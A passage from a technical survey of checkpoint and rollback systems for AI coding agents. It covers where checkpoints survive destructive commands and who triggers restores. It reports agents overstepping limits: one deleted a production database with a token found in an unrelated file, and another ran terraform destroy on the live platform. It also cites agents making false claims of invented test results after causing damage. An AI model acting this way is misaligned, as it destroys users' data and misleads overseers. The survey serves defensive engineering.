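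A crash stops every program in the sandbox, whereas most programs may keep running after a mistaken `rm`. These figures are therefore better evidence of how often later work depends on running programs than of how often a file rollback would fail. The type of work also matters. In a separate test on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every task. The outcome of these tasks depends mainly on the final code, and the agents rarely needed a program to keep running.

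Saving memory is the slow part of checkpointing. The usual Linux tool, CRIU, freezes a group of processes and writes their memory and open files to disk. On a fast server, 16 simultaneous CRIU checkpoints of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 of 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

### DeltaBox

*DeltaBox* makes these checkpoints use fewer resources by saving only what has changed. In the bug-fixing sessions *DeltaBox* analysed, each step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

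For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can change its layers while programs have files open. Each open file has a number identifying its set of layers. If the number is out of date when a program next uses the file, the kernel looks the file up again in the current layers. OverlayFS runs on top of XFS, a filesystem that can share unchanged blocks between two copies of a file, so changing one line of a large file no longer requires copying all of it.

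For memory, DeltaBox relies on `fork`, the system call a Linux process uses to copy itself. This also uses copy-on-write, so both processes share the same memory at first, and the kernel copies a page (a small block of memory) only when one of them changes it.

A checkpoint takes place while the agent waits for the model's next reply:

1. The worker process, which carries out the agent's actions, finishes its current action and pauses.
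2. It forks, and DeltaBox freezes the copy.
3. DeltaBox makes the writable file layer read-only and adds a new one.
4. CRIU writes the frozen process to disk in the background, as a slower fallback.

To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current worker, switches to the checkpoint's file layers and forks the frozen copy. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. It receives no commands until both its files and its memory are restored.

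DeltaBox's developers tested it with a tree search on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries several ways to fix a bug and repeatedly returns to earlier states. Runs averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. DeltaBox needed 10.83 ms of work per checkpoint, all of it done while the agent was waiting for the model, and 1.86 ms per restore. E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker that the developers ran on their own server, took 1,072.0 ms per checkpoint and 424.7 ms per restore. When DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen copy to save memory, restoring through the CRIU fallback took 9.29 ms.

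The time each checkpoint takes matters more than the time a restore takes. Someone who has just lost a project won't care whether the restore takes two milliseconds or half a second. But at just over one second each, checkpoints before 300 commands would add more than five minutes to a session, which might lead a user to turn them off.

But the two systems save different things. E2B saves the whole virtual machine, and it spends more than half of its restore time waiting for the agent to respond after the machine resumes. DeltaBox restores a process inside a machine that is still running, and doesn't save the guest's kernel or any files outside its managed project directory. If the agent runs `rm -rf /*` as root, an earlier E2B snapshot still contains the deleted system programs, but a DeltaBox checkpoint doesn't. DeltaBox suits an agent that often backtracks, while an occasional full snapshot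 protects better against a ruined system.

Fast checkpoints also use more memory, because every frozen copy keeps the old versions of pages that the worker has since changed. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original level within 28 checkpoints. The quick `fork` works only for a worker with a single thread, since `fork` copies only the thread that calls it. For agents such as Codex, which run several threads and other programs, DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy.

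### Crab

Crab saves both files and memory but avoids checkpoints that would contain nothing new. It runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and works with unmodified agents. Its file checkpoints are ZFS snapshots and its process checkpoints come from CRIU. (Guo and colleagues use the same two tools in their system Planarian, which also tries to reverse changes to remote services.)

One part of Crab passes messages between the agent and the model, so it can detect that a command has finished when the agent sends its next request. Another part then reports what the command changed. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record which files the command created, wrote to, renamed or deleted. Crab separately checks whether processes have started or stopped and whether any have changed their memory.

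After each command, Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither, depending on what the command changed. A command that only lists files needs no new checkpoint, because the last one still matches the environment. Crab saves while the model works on its reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it back until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent never runs a command before Crab has saved the changes from the previous one.

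Wu, Chang and colleagues tested Crab with three agents, giving each 100 tasks it had already solved. They replayed the recorded sessions with one crash in each. With Crab, every task succeeded, and the sessions took at most 1.9% longer than sessions without crashes or checkpoints. Restoring only the conversation and files worked in 28% of the Terminal-Bench tasks for Claude Code and 42% for another agent, iFlow CLI.

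Crab skipped the checkpoint after 87% of Claude Code's turns. This saves a lot of work when many sandboxes share a machine. With 96 sandboxes on one server, taking a full checkpoint after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. A file checkpoint usually took 20 to 100 ms, and one that included processes took 700 to 1,000 ms.

Skipping checkpoints is safe only if Crab detects every change that matters. The researchers compared its decisions with their own labels for 2,063 turns and found no missed changes. Crab wrongly reported a change in 2.3% of the turns that had left the files unchanged, which only adds an unnecessary snapshot. These results come from simulated crashes, not destructive commands. After a deletion, Crab would save the damaged state as its newest checkpoint, and someone would have to choose an earlier one from its history.

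### What triggers a checkpoint

Hermes uses the text of a shell command to determine whether to take a checkpoint, so it makes the same mistakes as any filter that works this way. For example, `make` isn't on its list of commands that trigger a checkpoint, so Hermes saves nothing before `make` runs a destructive build script. The user then has to rely on an earlier checkpoint from the session, if there is a usable one. A command's text usually gives little warning that it will change files. Among 12,483 shell commands that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, only 5.3% contained a redirect, one of the few visible signs that a command writes to a file.

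It is safer to recognise harmless commands and take a checkpoint before or after all others, because an unnecessary checkpoint takes only a fraction of a second, while a missing one can mean losing the whole project. DeltaBox has an optional mode that does this to save memory. It skips the process checkpoint only if every part of a command is on a list of read-only programs, and it still saves the file layer if any file has changed, so a mistake in the list doesn't lose a file change. YoloFS and Cline take checkpoints after shell commands without judging whether the commands are dangerous, and Crab checks a command's effects instead of its text.

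The table compares the systems. "Shell changes" means changes that shell commands make to the files in the second column.

| System | Files | Shell changes | Processes | Trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code file checkpointing | Those its edit tools change | No | No | An edit by one of these tools | A copy of each edited file |
| Hermes | Project files up to 10 MB, with exclusions | Only if a checkpoint came first | No | First edit or recognised command per directory and turn | Up to 500 MB of storage by default |
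| Cline | The workspace | Yes | No | Edits and terminal commands | Storage that grows without a default limit |
| YoloFS | All files the agent can reach | Yes | No | Every command, by default | File access within 2% of ext4's speed |
| DeltaBox | The project directory it manages | Yes | Yes | Every completed action | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| Crab | The sandbox's filesystem | Yes | Yes | A turn that changed something | 20 to 100 ms for files, up to about 1 s with processes |
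| E2B | The whole virtual disk | Yes | Yes | A request from the developer's program | 1,072.0 ms to save, 424.7 ms to restore |

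## Where must checkpoints be kept to survive the command?

Keeping a checkpoint in a different directory from the files protects it from some commands and makes no difference for others.

### What a file and its checkpoint can share

A failure domain is the group of things that one fault or command can destroy together, and it differs from command to command. Suppose Ana keeps her project in `/home/ana/shop` and its checkpoints in `/var/checkpoints`. The checkpoints survive a command that deletes the project, but a command that overwrites the disk destroys both because the two directories are on the same device.

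A file and its checkpoint can share a failure domain in four ways:

- **Path:** `rm -r` deletes everything below its starting directory, including other filesystems mounted there.
- **Device:** a raw write ignores directories and overwrites blocks by number.
- **Free space:** a program that fills the disk can leave no room for the next checkpoint.
- **Authority:** if one login or access key can delete both copies, it doesn't matter how far apart they are.

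Shared authority is the easiest to overlook, because neither the paths nor the disks reveal it.

The table compares five places to keep a checkpoint. It assumes the agent has root access in its own environment and the checkpoint was complete before the command ran. "Full disk" means the agent has filled the filesystem it works in. "Administrator credentials" means the most powerful login for that storage, such as root for a local disk or the owner's login for a cloud account. Incidents described below confirm the entries marked †. The others are inferences from how the storage works.

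| Checkpoint location | Recursive deletion | Raw write to the agent's disk | Full disk | Deletion with administrator credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project directory | Lost † | Probably lost | Survives, but new ones fail | Lost |
| Elsewhere on the same filesystem | Survives deletion of the project, not of everything from the root | Probably lost | Survives, but new ones fail | Lost |
| Another filesystem on the same disk | Survives if unmounted or read-only | Depends on how far the write gets | Survives | Lost |
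| Host or provider storage outside the sandbox | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost † |
| Separate account with a retention lock | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives until the lock expires |

Keeping checkpoints on a separate filesystem doesn't by itself protect them from a recursive deletion, since `rm -rf /*` enters every mounted filesystem it finds. Mounting the filesystem read-only helps, as does mounting it only while a checkpoint is being saved. Host storage has no path inside the sandbox unless someone has mounted it there.

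Whether checkpoints survive a raw write depends on which blocks it overwrites. Suppose a 500 GB disk has the system on the first 100 GB and a separate filesystem for checkpoints on the rest. Writing a 4 GB image to `/dev/sda` destroys the main partition table and the start of the system's filesystem, but doesn't reach the checkpoints. A specialist could recover them using the spare partition table at the end of the disk. If the agent writes zeros to the whole disk or discards the whole device, the checkpoints are lost too. In a microVM, the same commands change only the virtual disk, so a copy the host keeps separately is safe.

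A command run with administrator credentials can bypass most of this separation. Root can mount the spare filesystem and erase it, and a host administrator can delete every snapshot on the host. The last row is the exception because a strict retention lock prevents even an administrator from deleting checkpoints before a set date.

### Snapshots that share a disk with the original

A copy-on-write snapshot shares unchanged data with the live files instead of duplicating it. If Ana takes a ZFS snapshot of a 20 GB project and then changes 100 MB, ZFS keeps the old and new versions of those 100 MB. It normally stores the other 19.9 GB only once, in blocks that the snapshot and the live project share. A raw write to one of those blocks damages both the snapshot and the project. A full copy on the same disk would occupy different blocks, but it would still be lost if the disk failed.

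Snapshots like this are good for undoing an edit or an `rm`, but they aren't backups. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* quotes a similar warning about volume backups from the cloud provider Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

Sharing blocks also puts snapshots at risk when the disk fills up. Deleting a file frees no space while a snapshot still contains it, so an agent trying to free space may go on to delete the snapshots.

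Storage systems respond differently when a copy-on-write store fills up. An older-style LVM snapshot becomes invalid, but the live volume stays usable. Newer LVM snapshots share a pool of space with the live volume, and when the pool is full, writes that need new space wait for a minute by default and then fail. ZFS and Btrfs keep their snapshots and reject new data. A host that runs out of space for a virtual machine's disk typically pauses the machine or returns write errors to it.

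Refusing new data is the safer response for recovery, because the agent's work stops but the old state survives. Capping the space the agent can use would be safer still, because its files couldn't crowd out the checkpoints.

### Where YoloFS and DeltaBox keep their data

YoloFS keeps its journal and file store as ordinary files in the user's existing filesystem, usually on the same disk as the originals. Their location puts them in the table's second row, but they are better protected than that because Zhong and colleagues make the YoloFS view the root of the file tree for every agent command. Running `rm -rf /*` in that view only records deletions. Even if the agent found and deleted the file store's directory, that would presumably only stage more changes. The journal and store also survive a crash, after which the helper program rebuilds the agent's view from them.

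This protection works only if every write goes through YoloFS. An agent running as root might be able to bypass it by writing directly to `/dev/sda`, which could ruin Ana's originals, the journal and the stored versions together. The agent might also mount the same disk at a second location and delete the store there. These are inferences from the design, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test them. These risks matter mostly to people who give an agent `sudo`, and a sandbox that hides the disks and forbids mounting should prevent both.

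DeltaBox is more exposed because, according to *DeltaBox*, the file layers and the process images written by CRIU are on the virtual machine's own root disk. The frozen processes are in the machine's memory, and a daemon inside the machine carries out each checkpoint and restore. The controller on the host keeps an index of the checkpoints. If an agent with root access overwrote `/dev/vda`, the index would list checkpoints whose contents no longer existed. A frozen process might survive in memory for a while, but it would resume on a ruined filesystem.

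In the developers' tests, the project's original source code and Python environment were safer because they were on the virtual machine's second, read-only disk. After a raw write to the root disk, an operator could attach the second disk to a new machine and start again, without the agent's changes.

DeltaBox is fast partly because it keeps its checkpoints inside the virtual machine, so a restore never has to leave it. The occasional full snapshot is there to guard against a ruined system, so it should be kept on the host, where Crab and E2B already keep theirs.

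### The deletion through Windows junctions

The September 2026 deletion mentioned earlier shows that a failure domain can be larger than the directory tree suggests. The developer's Reddit post is gone, so the details come from press reports. The agent had finished ten of eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-option data. For the last one, it had to rebuild a test copy of the project. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the project's build script couldn't refresh the old copy in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script.

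The agent had tried to make the script safe. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but the links in the test copy were junctions. Windows treats a junction as a different kind of link, and Python's usual test for symbolic links returns false for one. TechRadar instead describes the flaw as a check that protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. In both accounts, the script went through the junctions into the live project.

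Git's data was in the live project too. The script deleted the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` directories inside `.git`, which hold the stored file contents, the names of branches and the record of recent changes. The index, Git's list of files for the next commit, survived with 7,221 paths, but it contains only names and checksums.

This case is the table's top left entry. Local Git history is a good defence against a bad edit, but here it was inside the folder where the deletion started, along with the files. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly, and commenters pointed out that a remote copy would have saved the project. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, some also suggested Windows shadow copies. These are on the same disk but outside the user's folders, so the script would probably have missed them if Windows had been making any.

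A remote copy isn't fully protected if the agent can write to it. An agent with permission to push can also force-push, which replaces a branch's history on the remote with the agent's version. Git hosting services let the owner forbid force pushes on chosen branches.

### PocketOS

The loss of the PocketOS database on 24 April 2026 involved shared authority. Crane, the company's founder, says that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, which is used for testing. It found that two credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed an access token to do so and found one in an unrelated file.

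PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names. Crane says the company had no warning that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database and its volume backups were gone. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why a model acted, but a person could have made the same guess.

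When Crane published his account about 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the customer later got all its data back. He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" in another location for every customer, even those who haven't set up any backups. He suggests that the volume backups, which customers manage themselves, had only become unavailable in the dashboard because the deletion of the volume extended to them.

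Abdelwahab doesn't identify the copy Railway used. His description is hard to reconcile with Crane's, since backups stored on a deleted volume should have been lost with it. Under either account, the token gave enough access to delete PocketOS's database and every recent backup the company could see.

The two also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full power over the account and customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token could apply to just one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. If PocketOS had used a token limited to staging, the request to delete a production volume should have failed.

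Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but deletion requests made directly to the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to API requests and to the backups.

A delay on deletion doesn't necessarily cover other ways to lose data. In *Production Data Loss*, a May 2026 post on Railway's help forum, muckenhammer-create reported replacing a database volume by mistake. The reply explained that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period and indicated that a wiped one does not. There may therefore be no delay when an agent empties a database or overwrites a volume, and undoing the damage would require an earlier version of the data.

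Railway can also archive a Postgres database's change log in a storage bucket instead of on the volume. A customer can use the archive to restore the database to a chosen moment, such as the minute before an agent emptied a table. The bucket is still with the same provider, so the customer should check whether the agent's token can delete it.

Restoring a checkpoint can destroy others. When a customer restores a Railway volume backup, Railway removes all newer backups. It keeps the previous volume, but a customer who restores too old a backup can't then switch to a newer one.

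### DataTalks.Club

In another case, the snapshots disappeared because they belonged to the database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how, on 26 February 2026, he lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning to work with data. Claude Code was managing the platform's Amazon servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description and records what it manages in a state file.

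Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account shows that it took a second step to turn the mistake into a deletion:

1. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent started doing so with Amazon's command-line tool.
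3. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform files from the old computer and pointed the agent to them, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the files and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. He didn't notice.
5. The agent then decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. The command deleted everything in the state file, including the database, its private network and the load balancers.

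Grigorev had approved of the last step because it seemed logical to remove resources with the program that had created them. The command was correct for the state file it was meant to use. As with the variable in Guillemot's test script, the danger was in data that the command's text didn't show.

Amazon had taken a snapshot of the database every night, but Grigorev couldn't find any in his account. Amazon's support staff told him that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. By default, Amazon deletes automated backups along with their database and keeps only the snapshots the user made separately. The nightly snapshots could survive a failed disk or an `rm` on the server, but not a command that deleted the database itself.

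The support staff then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone came back with 1,943,200 rows. To get a faster response, he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Both companies recovered their data from copies that they hadn't known about and couldn't have deleted. This is some evidence for keeping copies that the customer has no authority to delete. Relying on unknown copies would be a poor recovery plan, though, because neither company had been promised that a copy would exist.

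Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself. He has added backups that Terraform doesn't manage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. Each night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

These measures would very likely stop a repeat of the same accident, but they offer less protection from an agent with broad access to the Amazon account. Someone with enough permission can switch off deletion protection from the command line, as Grigorev notes, and can delete backups that Terraform doesn't manage. This could plausibly happen, since the agent had been deleting resources with Amazon's command-line tool just before it turned to Terraform. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, includes the argument that limiting access matters more than trying to block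 every dangerous command.

### Self-securing storage

In 2000, John Strunk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University addressed a stricter version of this problem, in which an intruder has full control of the computer. Their design, called self-securing storage, uses a storage device that runs its own software and treats every request from the computer as untrustworthy. When the computer overwrites or deletes something, the device keeps the old version for a guaranteed period. Only an administrator using a separate, protected channel can remove old versions early.

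Strunk and colleagues estimated that disks of the time could hold several weeks of old versions. If an intruder filled the device with junk, discarding the oldest versions would let the intruder erase the history, and refusing all writes would stop the computer from working. They preferred to slow down whichever client was filling the device, giving an administrator time to step in.

An agent with root access can send the same commands as that intruder, whatever its intentions. The host of a virtual machine can act as the storage device. If the host keeps old versions of the virtual disk's blocks, running `dd` in the guest only adds new versions, and the guest has no command to remove the old ones.

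### Separate credentials, delays and locks

If the agent's machine uploads its own backups to cloud storage, it needs a credential, and many credentials that can upload files can also overwrite or delete them. It is safer for an external controller to fetch the data with its own credential. If the machine has to upload, the owner can give it permission to add files but not delete them, and turn on versioning so that an upload under an existing name doesn't replace the older file.

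The controller's credential also has to be somewhere the agent can't read. In the PocketOS case, the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. A separate cloud account is a stronger boundary than a separate key in the same account, because even the owner's login for the working account has no permissions in the other account unless someone grants them.

Delayed deletion is useful when a credential must be able to delete data. It costs little, and the user can reverse a mistake without asking the provider for help. It fails if nobody notices the deletion before the delay ends, or if the same credential can also cancel the delay and erase the data immediately.

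A retention lock doesn't have this weakness if it is strict enough. Amazon's S3 storage has two kinds. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account owner, can delete a locked version or shorten its lock, although closing the account still removes the data. Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club had a lock of this kind, so the table's last row is based on the provider's rules rather than an incident.

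A strict lock prevents the owner from deleting a checkpoint before the lock expires, even if it contains a password or a customer's personal data. The owner must also keep paying to store checkpoints that turn out to be useless. An agent that runs 300 commands a day and changes 50 MB with each would add 15 GB a day, so a 30-day lock on every checkpoint would keep about 450 GB in storage for one agent.

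It is cheaper to keep the frequent checkpoints on the host and copy one a day to the locked account. After a destructive command inside the sandbox, the user loses one command's work. If someone misuses an administrator's credentials and deletes the host's checkpoints too, the user loses at most about a day's work.

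## Who notices the damage, and who starts the restore?

Even a checkpoint in a locked account doesn't help until a person or program decides to restore it. The easiest way to automate that decision is to check the command's exit code, which is normally zero for success.

### Rolling back when a command fails

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that treats each command like a database transaction, which either takes full effect or changes nothing. The prototype classifies a command by its text and then does one of three things:

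- It runs commands that it recognises as low-risk, such as `ls` and `git status`, without a checkpoint.
- It blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /` and `mkfs`.
- Before any other command that may change files, such as `pip install` or `sed -i`, it copies the workspace. If the command returns a non-zero exit code, the prototype restores the copy and reports an error to the agent. If the command returns zero, the prototype discards the copy.

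This works well for a package installation that fails halfway, but most destructive commands succeed. Suppose Ana's agent runs `find src -delete` in her project and the command isn't on the list. The prototype copies the project, then `find` deletes all the source code and returns zero, so the prototype discards the complete checkpoint it made a second earlier.

A command can also return a non-zero exit code when it has done no damage. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and a test program usually returns a non-zero code if any test fails. If the agent writes a new file and runs the tests in the same command, one failed test makes the prototype remove the new file.

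Yan tested the prototype with 20 attempts in each of four categories: low-risk commands, listed destructive commands, commands that failed and left a corrupted state, and valid changes. All 80 attempts had the intended result, but none tested the prototype's main weakness, which is unlisted destructive commands that succeed.

A package installation took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is about 39% of 4.69. Most of that extra time was spent copying a 250 MB workspace, so a workspace ten times as large might add about 18 seconds to every such command. Copy-on-write snapshots would remove most of this delay, but the exit-code rule would still need a second source of evidence and a checkpoint that is kept after the command finishes.

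### Heartbeats, tests and the agent's own judgement

A heartbeat is a signal that a process sends at regular intervals so that another process can detect when it stops. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recovers from crashes during agent training. In one set-up, a conventional heartbeat took about 30 seconds to show that a process running the model had failed. Belayer adds a standby process on the same machine, which watches a file whose timestamp the main process keeps updating.

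An external controller can watch a sandbox's helper process in the same way. But a heartbeat shows only that the process sending it is alive. After `rm -rf /*`, a helper already in memory may keep sending heartbeats even though no new program can start. Having the helper start a new shell and run a trivial command such as `true` gives the controller better evidence. This check fails if the shell or the C library is missing, the process table is full or the helper is dead. It still succeeds if the agent has deleted only the project's files. Zhou and colleagues likewise exclude silent data corruption from the failures that Belayer handles.

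A command that times out may have done nothing, finished or stopped partway, and the controller can't detect which. Running it again could repeat its effects, so Belayer restores the files, processes and conversation from the same checkpoint and lets the model choose its next action again.

The agent may not recognise such a failure. In one example, Zhou and colleagues deliberately caused an out-of-memory error in the environment. The model took the error message for ordinary command output, assumed the task had a memory problem, and changed its approach without finding the actual bug.

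The public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues also suggest that agents are poor at noticing damage. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in the other 11%. Users noticed damage more often. In reports that showed whether they had noticed, 83% did so immediately, 10% did so later and 8% remained unaware, typically of a leaked password or key. The true share who notice immediately is probably lower, because people can't report a deletion they haven't discovered.

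Tests can detect missing source code or a broken library, but they rarely check documents, raw data or old results. A person reviewing the whole session might notice damage to those files, but only at the end, after many more commands have run. A summary of changed files is available sooner and doesn't depend on whether the project still runs.

### Eleven commands with hidden effects

Zhong and colleagues tested whether such summaries help an agent notice damage. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Three of the commands were readable scripts, and five ran other scripts through one or more intermediate files. The last three were compiled programs without source code, so the agent couldn't simply read them beforehand.

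With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of created, changed and deleted files after each command and could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers didn't tell it to look for damage. They ran the same tasks on four harnesses without YoloFS.

| Set-up | Damage to the real files | Agent asked the user first | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | Agent undid 8; 3 awaited the user's review |
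| Claude Code alone | 10 | 1 | None |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | None |
| Copilot CLI | 10 | 1 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 2 commands never ran |

Codex's result looks better than it is because, after its sandbox blocked each command, Codex asked for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might well have agreed.

In the eight successful cases with YoloFS, the file list did not match the command's apparent purpose. When a lint command, which should only check code for errors, deleted two files, Claude called this unusual and restored the previous snapshot. The agent did not need to know what the compiled program did to see that something was wrong.

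The other three changes looked plausible, and Claude accepted them all. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, which Claude considered normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two settings files. The user could still reject all three changes because YoloFS hadn't applied them to the real files, but the experiment didn't test whether a real user would do so.

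The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the lists short. A real build can change thousands of files, and one deleted document is easy to miss. A harness could list deletions first and group generated files, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. File lists also leave out killed processes and changes to remote services.

### Combining the agent's request with outside review

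An agent that notices its own mistake can start a rollback quickly, but the reports show that it often doesn't notice. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a second call to a language model as a reviewer. The reviewer decides whether to grant the agent's rollback requests, and it also examines the session at scheduled intervals when the agent hasn't asked for one.

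The number of steps until the next review depends on an urgency score, ρ, between 0 and 1:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

If the limits are 5 and 25 steps, the next review comes after 10 steps when the score is 0.75, and after 25 when it is 0. When the reviewer chooses a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. After a deletion, that would be the last checkpoint in which the file still exists.

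The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three long-task benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes its task, so the results are only indirect evidence about destructive commands.

*SafeHarness* (2026) uses a verifier to look for attacks. If the verifier confirms that planted instructions caused an action, the system immediately restores the latest checkpoint. But that checkpoint may already contain the damage if the verifier detects the attack late.

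After a rollback, the agent may also run the same command again. Yu and colleagues keep notes on the failed attempt outside the checkpoint, so the agent still has them after its files and conversation are restored. *SafeHarness* instead restores the agent's stored memory along with its files, because an attacker may have planted something in the memory. Keeping notes makes sense after an honest mistake, but restoring the memory is safer after an attack. *SafeHarness* also disables destructive tools after a rollback. After further rollbacks, it disables network access and then command execution, until the agent can only read.

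Refusing a command may not stop the agent from repeating it. Yan found that small models sometimes kept retrying a blocked command, and suggests telling them in advance that they are working in a sandbox that blocks some commands.

### Starting a restore without the damaged shell

A restore program inside the sandbox can undo a bad edit, but neither the agent nor the harness can start it once the shell or the helper process is gone. Something outside the sandbox must therefore be able to start a restore, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.

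Sprites, a sandbox service from the cloud company Fly.io, offers both routes. Sprites' *Checkpoints* recommends that unattended agents save and restore their own checkpoints with `sprite-env`, a program inside the sandbox. That is convenient after a failed package upgrade, but it may not work after `rm -rf /*`. From outside, a user can run `sprite restore v1`, or a controller can use the web interface described in Sprites' *Checkpoints API*. A restore from outside has four steps:

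1. The controller requests a list of checkpoints, which gives each one's ID, creation time and any comment.
2. It sends a restore request with the ID of the last good checkpoint.
3. Sprites stops the sandbox's services and replaces its writable layer with the saved one. The base image stays as it was.
4. The environment restarts and existing sessions end. Configured services start again, but programs that someone had started by hand do not.

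The `sprite restore` command returns before the restore finishes. A controller should therefore wait for the environment to restart, then test it by opening a new shell and checking a few known files.

Even a command sent from outside the sandbox can depend on the damaged environment inside it. In the Fly.io forum post *Sprites become unusable when agents checkpoint*, srobertson reported that a memory leak had made a sandbox hang. Requests to list or restore checkpoints hung too, and only destroying the sandbox still worked. srobertson asked for a stronger reset that could recover the latest checkpoint. This is one user's account, but it suggests that those requests needed a response from something inside the sandbox.

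Creating a new sandbox from the checkpoint avoids this problem. Wu, Li and colleagues describe E2B restoring its snapshots this way. According to E2B's *Create snapshot*, snapshots outlive the original sandbox, and requests to the platform go to a different address from requests to the helper process inside a sandbox. The damaged sandbox therefore shouldn't need to respond. Belayer also restores into a new container.

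A controller should stop the old sandbox before creating a replacement. A sandbox that no longer responds may still be running, and both sandboxes could then write to the same database. Keeping a copy of the damaged disk is also useful, because it may contain work done since the checkpoint.

### How far back the checkpoints reach

Suppose a controller takes a checkpoint of Ana's project every ten minutes and keeps the latest 20, which reach back at most 200 minutes. It saves the project at 9:55, and the agent deletes `orders.csv` at 10:00. At 13:15 the controller takes the 20th checkpoint since the deletion and discards the one from 9:55. If Ana notices the loss at 14:00, none of her 20 checkpoints contains the file.

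An agent can reach the same limit faster when its activity triggers the checkpoints. Hermes, for example, keeps at most 20 checkpoints, so 20 busy turns can push out the last good one in less than an hour.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem for scientific computing. If a system keeps k checkpoints at an interval T, the chance that none of them predates an error is at most the chance that noticing takes longer than (k − 1)T. They often assume an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. With an average delay of μ_d, the limit is then:

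e^(−(k − 1)T / μ_d)

With Ana's settings and an average delay of one hour, this limit is e^(−190/60), so up to about 4% of errors could go unnoticed until every good checkpoint is gone, even though the average delay is much shorter than 200 minutes. Keeping 40 checkpoints instead of 20 would reduce the limit to about 0.15%.

Keeping older checkpoints at wider intervals usually takes less storage. For instance, 20 ten-minute checkpoints, 24 hourly ones and 30 daily ones make 74 and reach back a month. Users lose more of their recent work when they restore an older checkpoint, but they can often copy out just the missing files instead. Sprites supports such copying for recent damage by making the last five checkpoints readable inside the sandbox. Restoring all of Ana's files at 14:00 would discard four hours of good work, while copying only `orders.csv` from an old checkpoint would not.

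Keeping only one checkpoint is risky even when detection is fast. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that a system may detect an error while it is saving its newest checkpoint. That checkpoint is then unusable, and recovery needs the one before it.

Aupy and colleagues propose checking the state just before saving it. If the check passes, the system can safely keep that checkpoint as a known good copy until a newer one passes. Their guarantee assumes that the check finds every error. For an agent's project, a check might run the tests, compare the number of files with the last count and open the database. Passing would make the checkpoint more trustworthy, but these checks could still miss a paragraph deleted from a document.

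### How often to take a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints take time, while rare ones leave more work to redo after a failure. Young's formula, published in 1974, estimates the interval that minimises the total time lost. Aupy and colleagues give it as:

T ≈ √(2Cμ) + C

Here C is the time needed to save one checkpoint and μ is the average time between failures. If saving takes one second and a failure happens every eight hours of work (28,800 seconds), the formula gives √57,600 + 1 = 241 seconds, so the controller should take a checkpoint roughly every four minutes.

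At that interval, checkpoints take about 0.4% of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, about two minutes in eight hours, which is also about 0.4%. A shorter interval would increase the time spent on checkpoints, and a longer one would increase the work lost to failures. With DeltaBox's 10.83 ms checkpoints, the best interval would be about 25 seconds.

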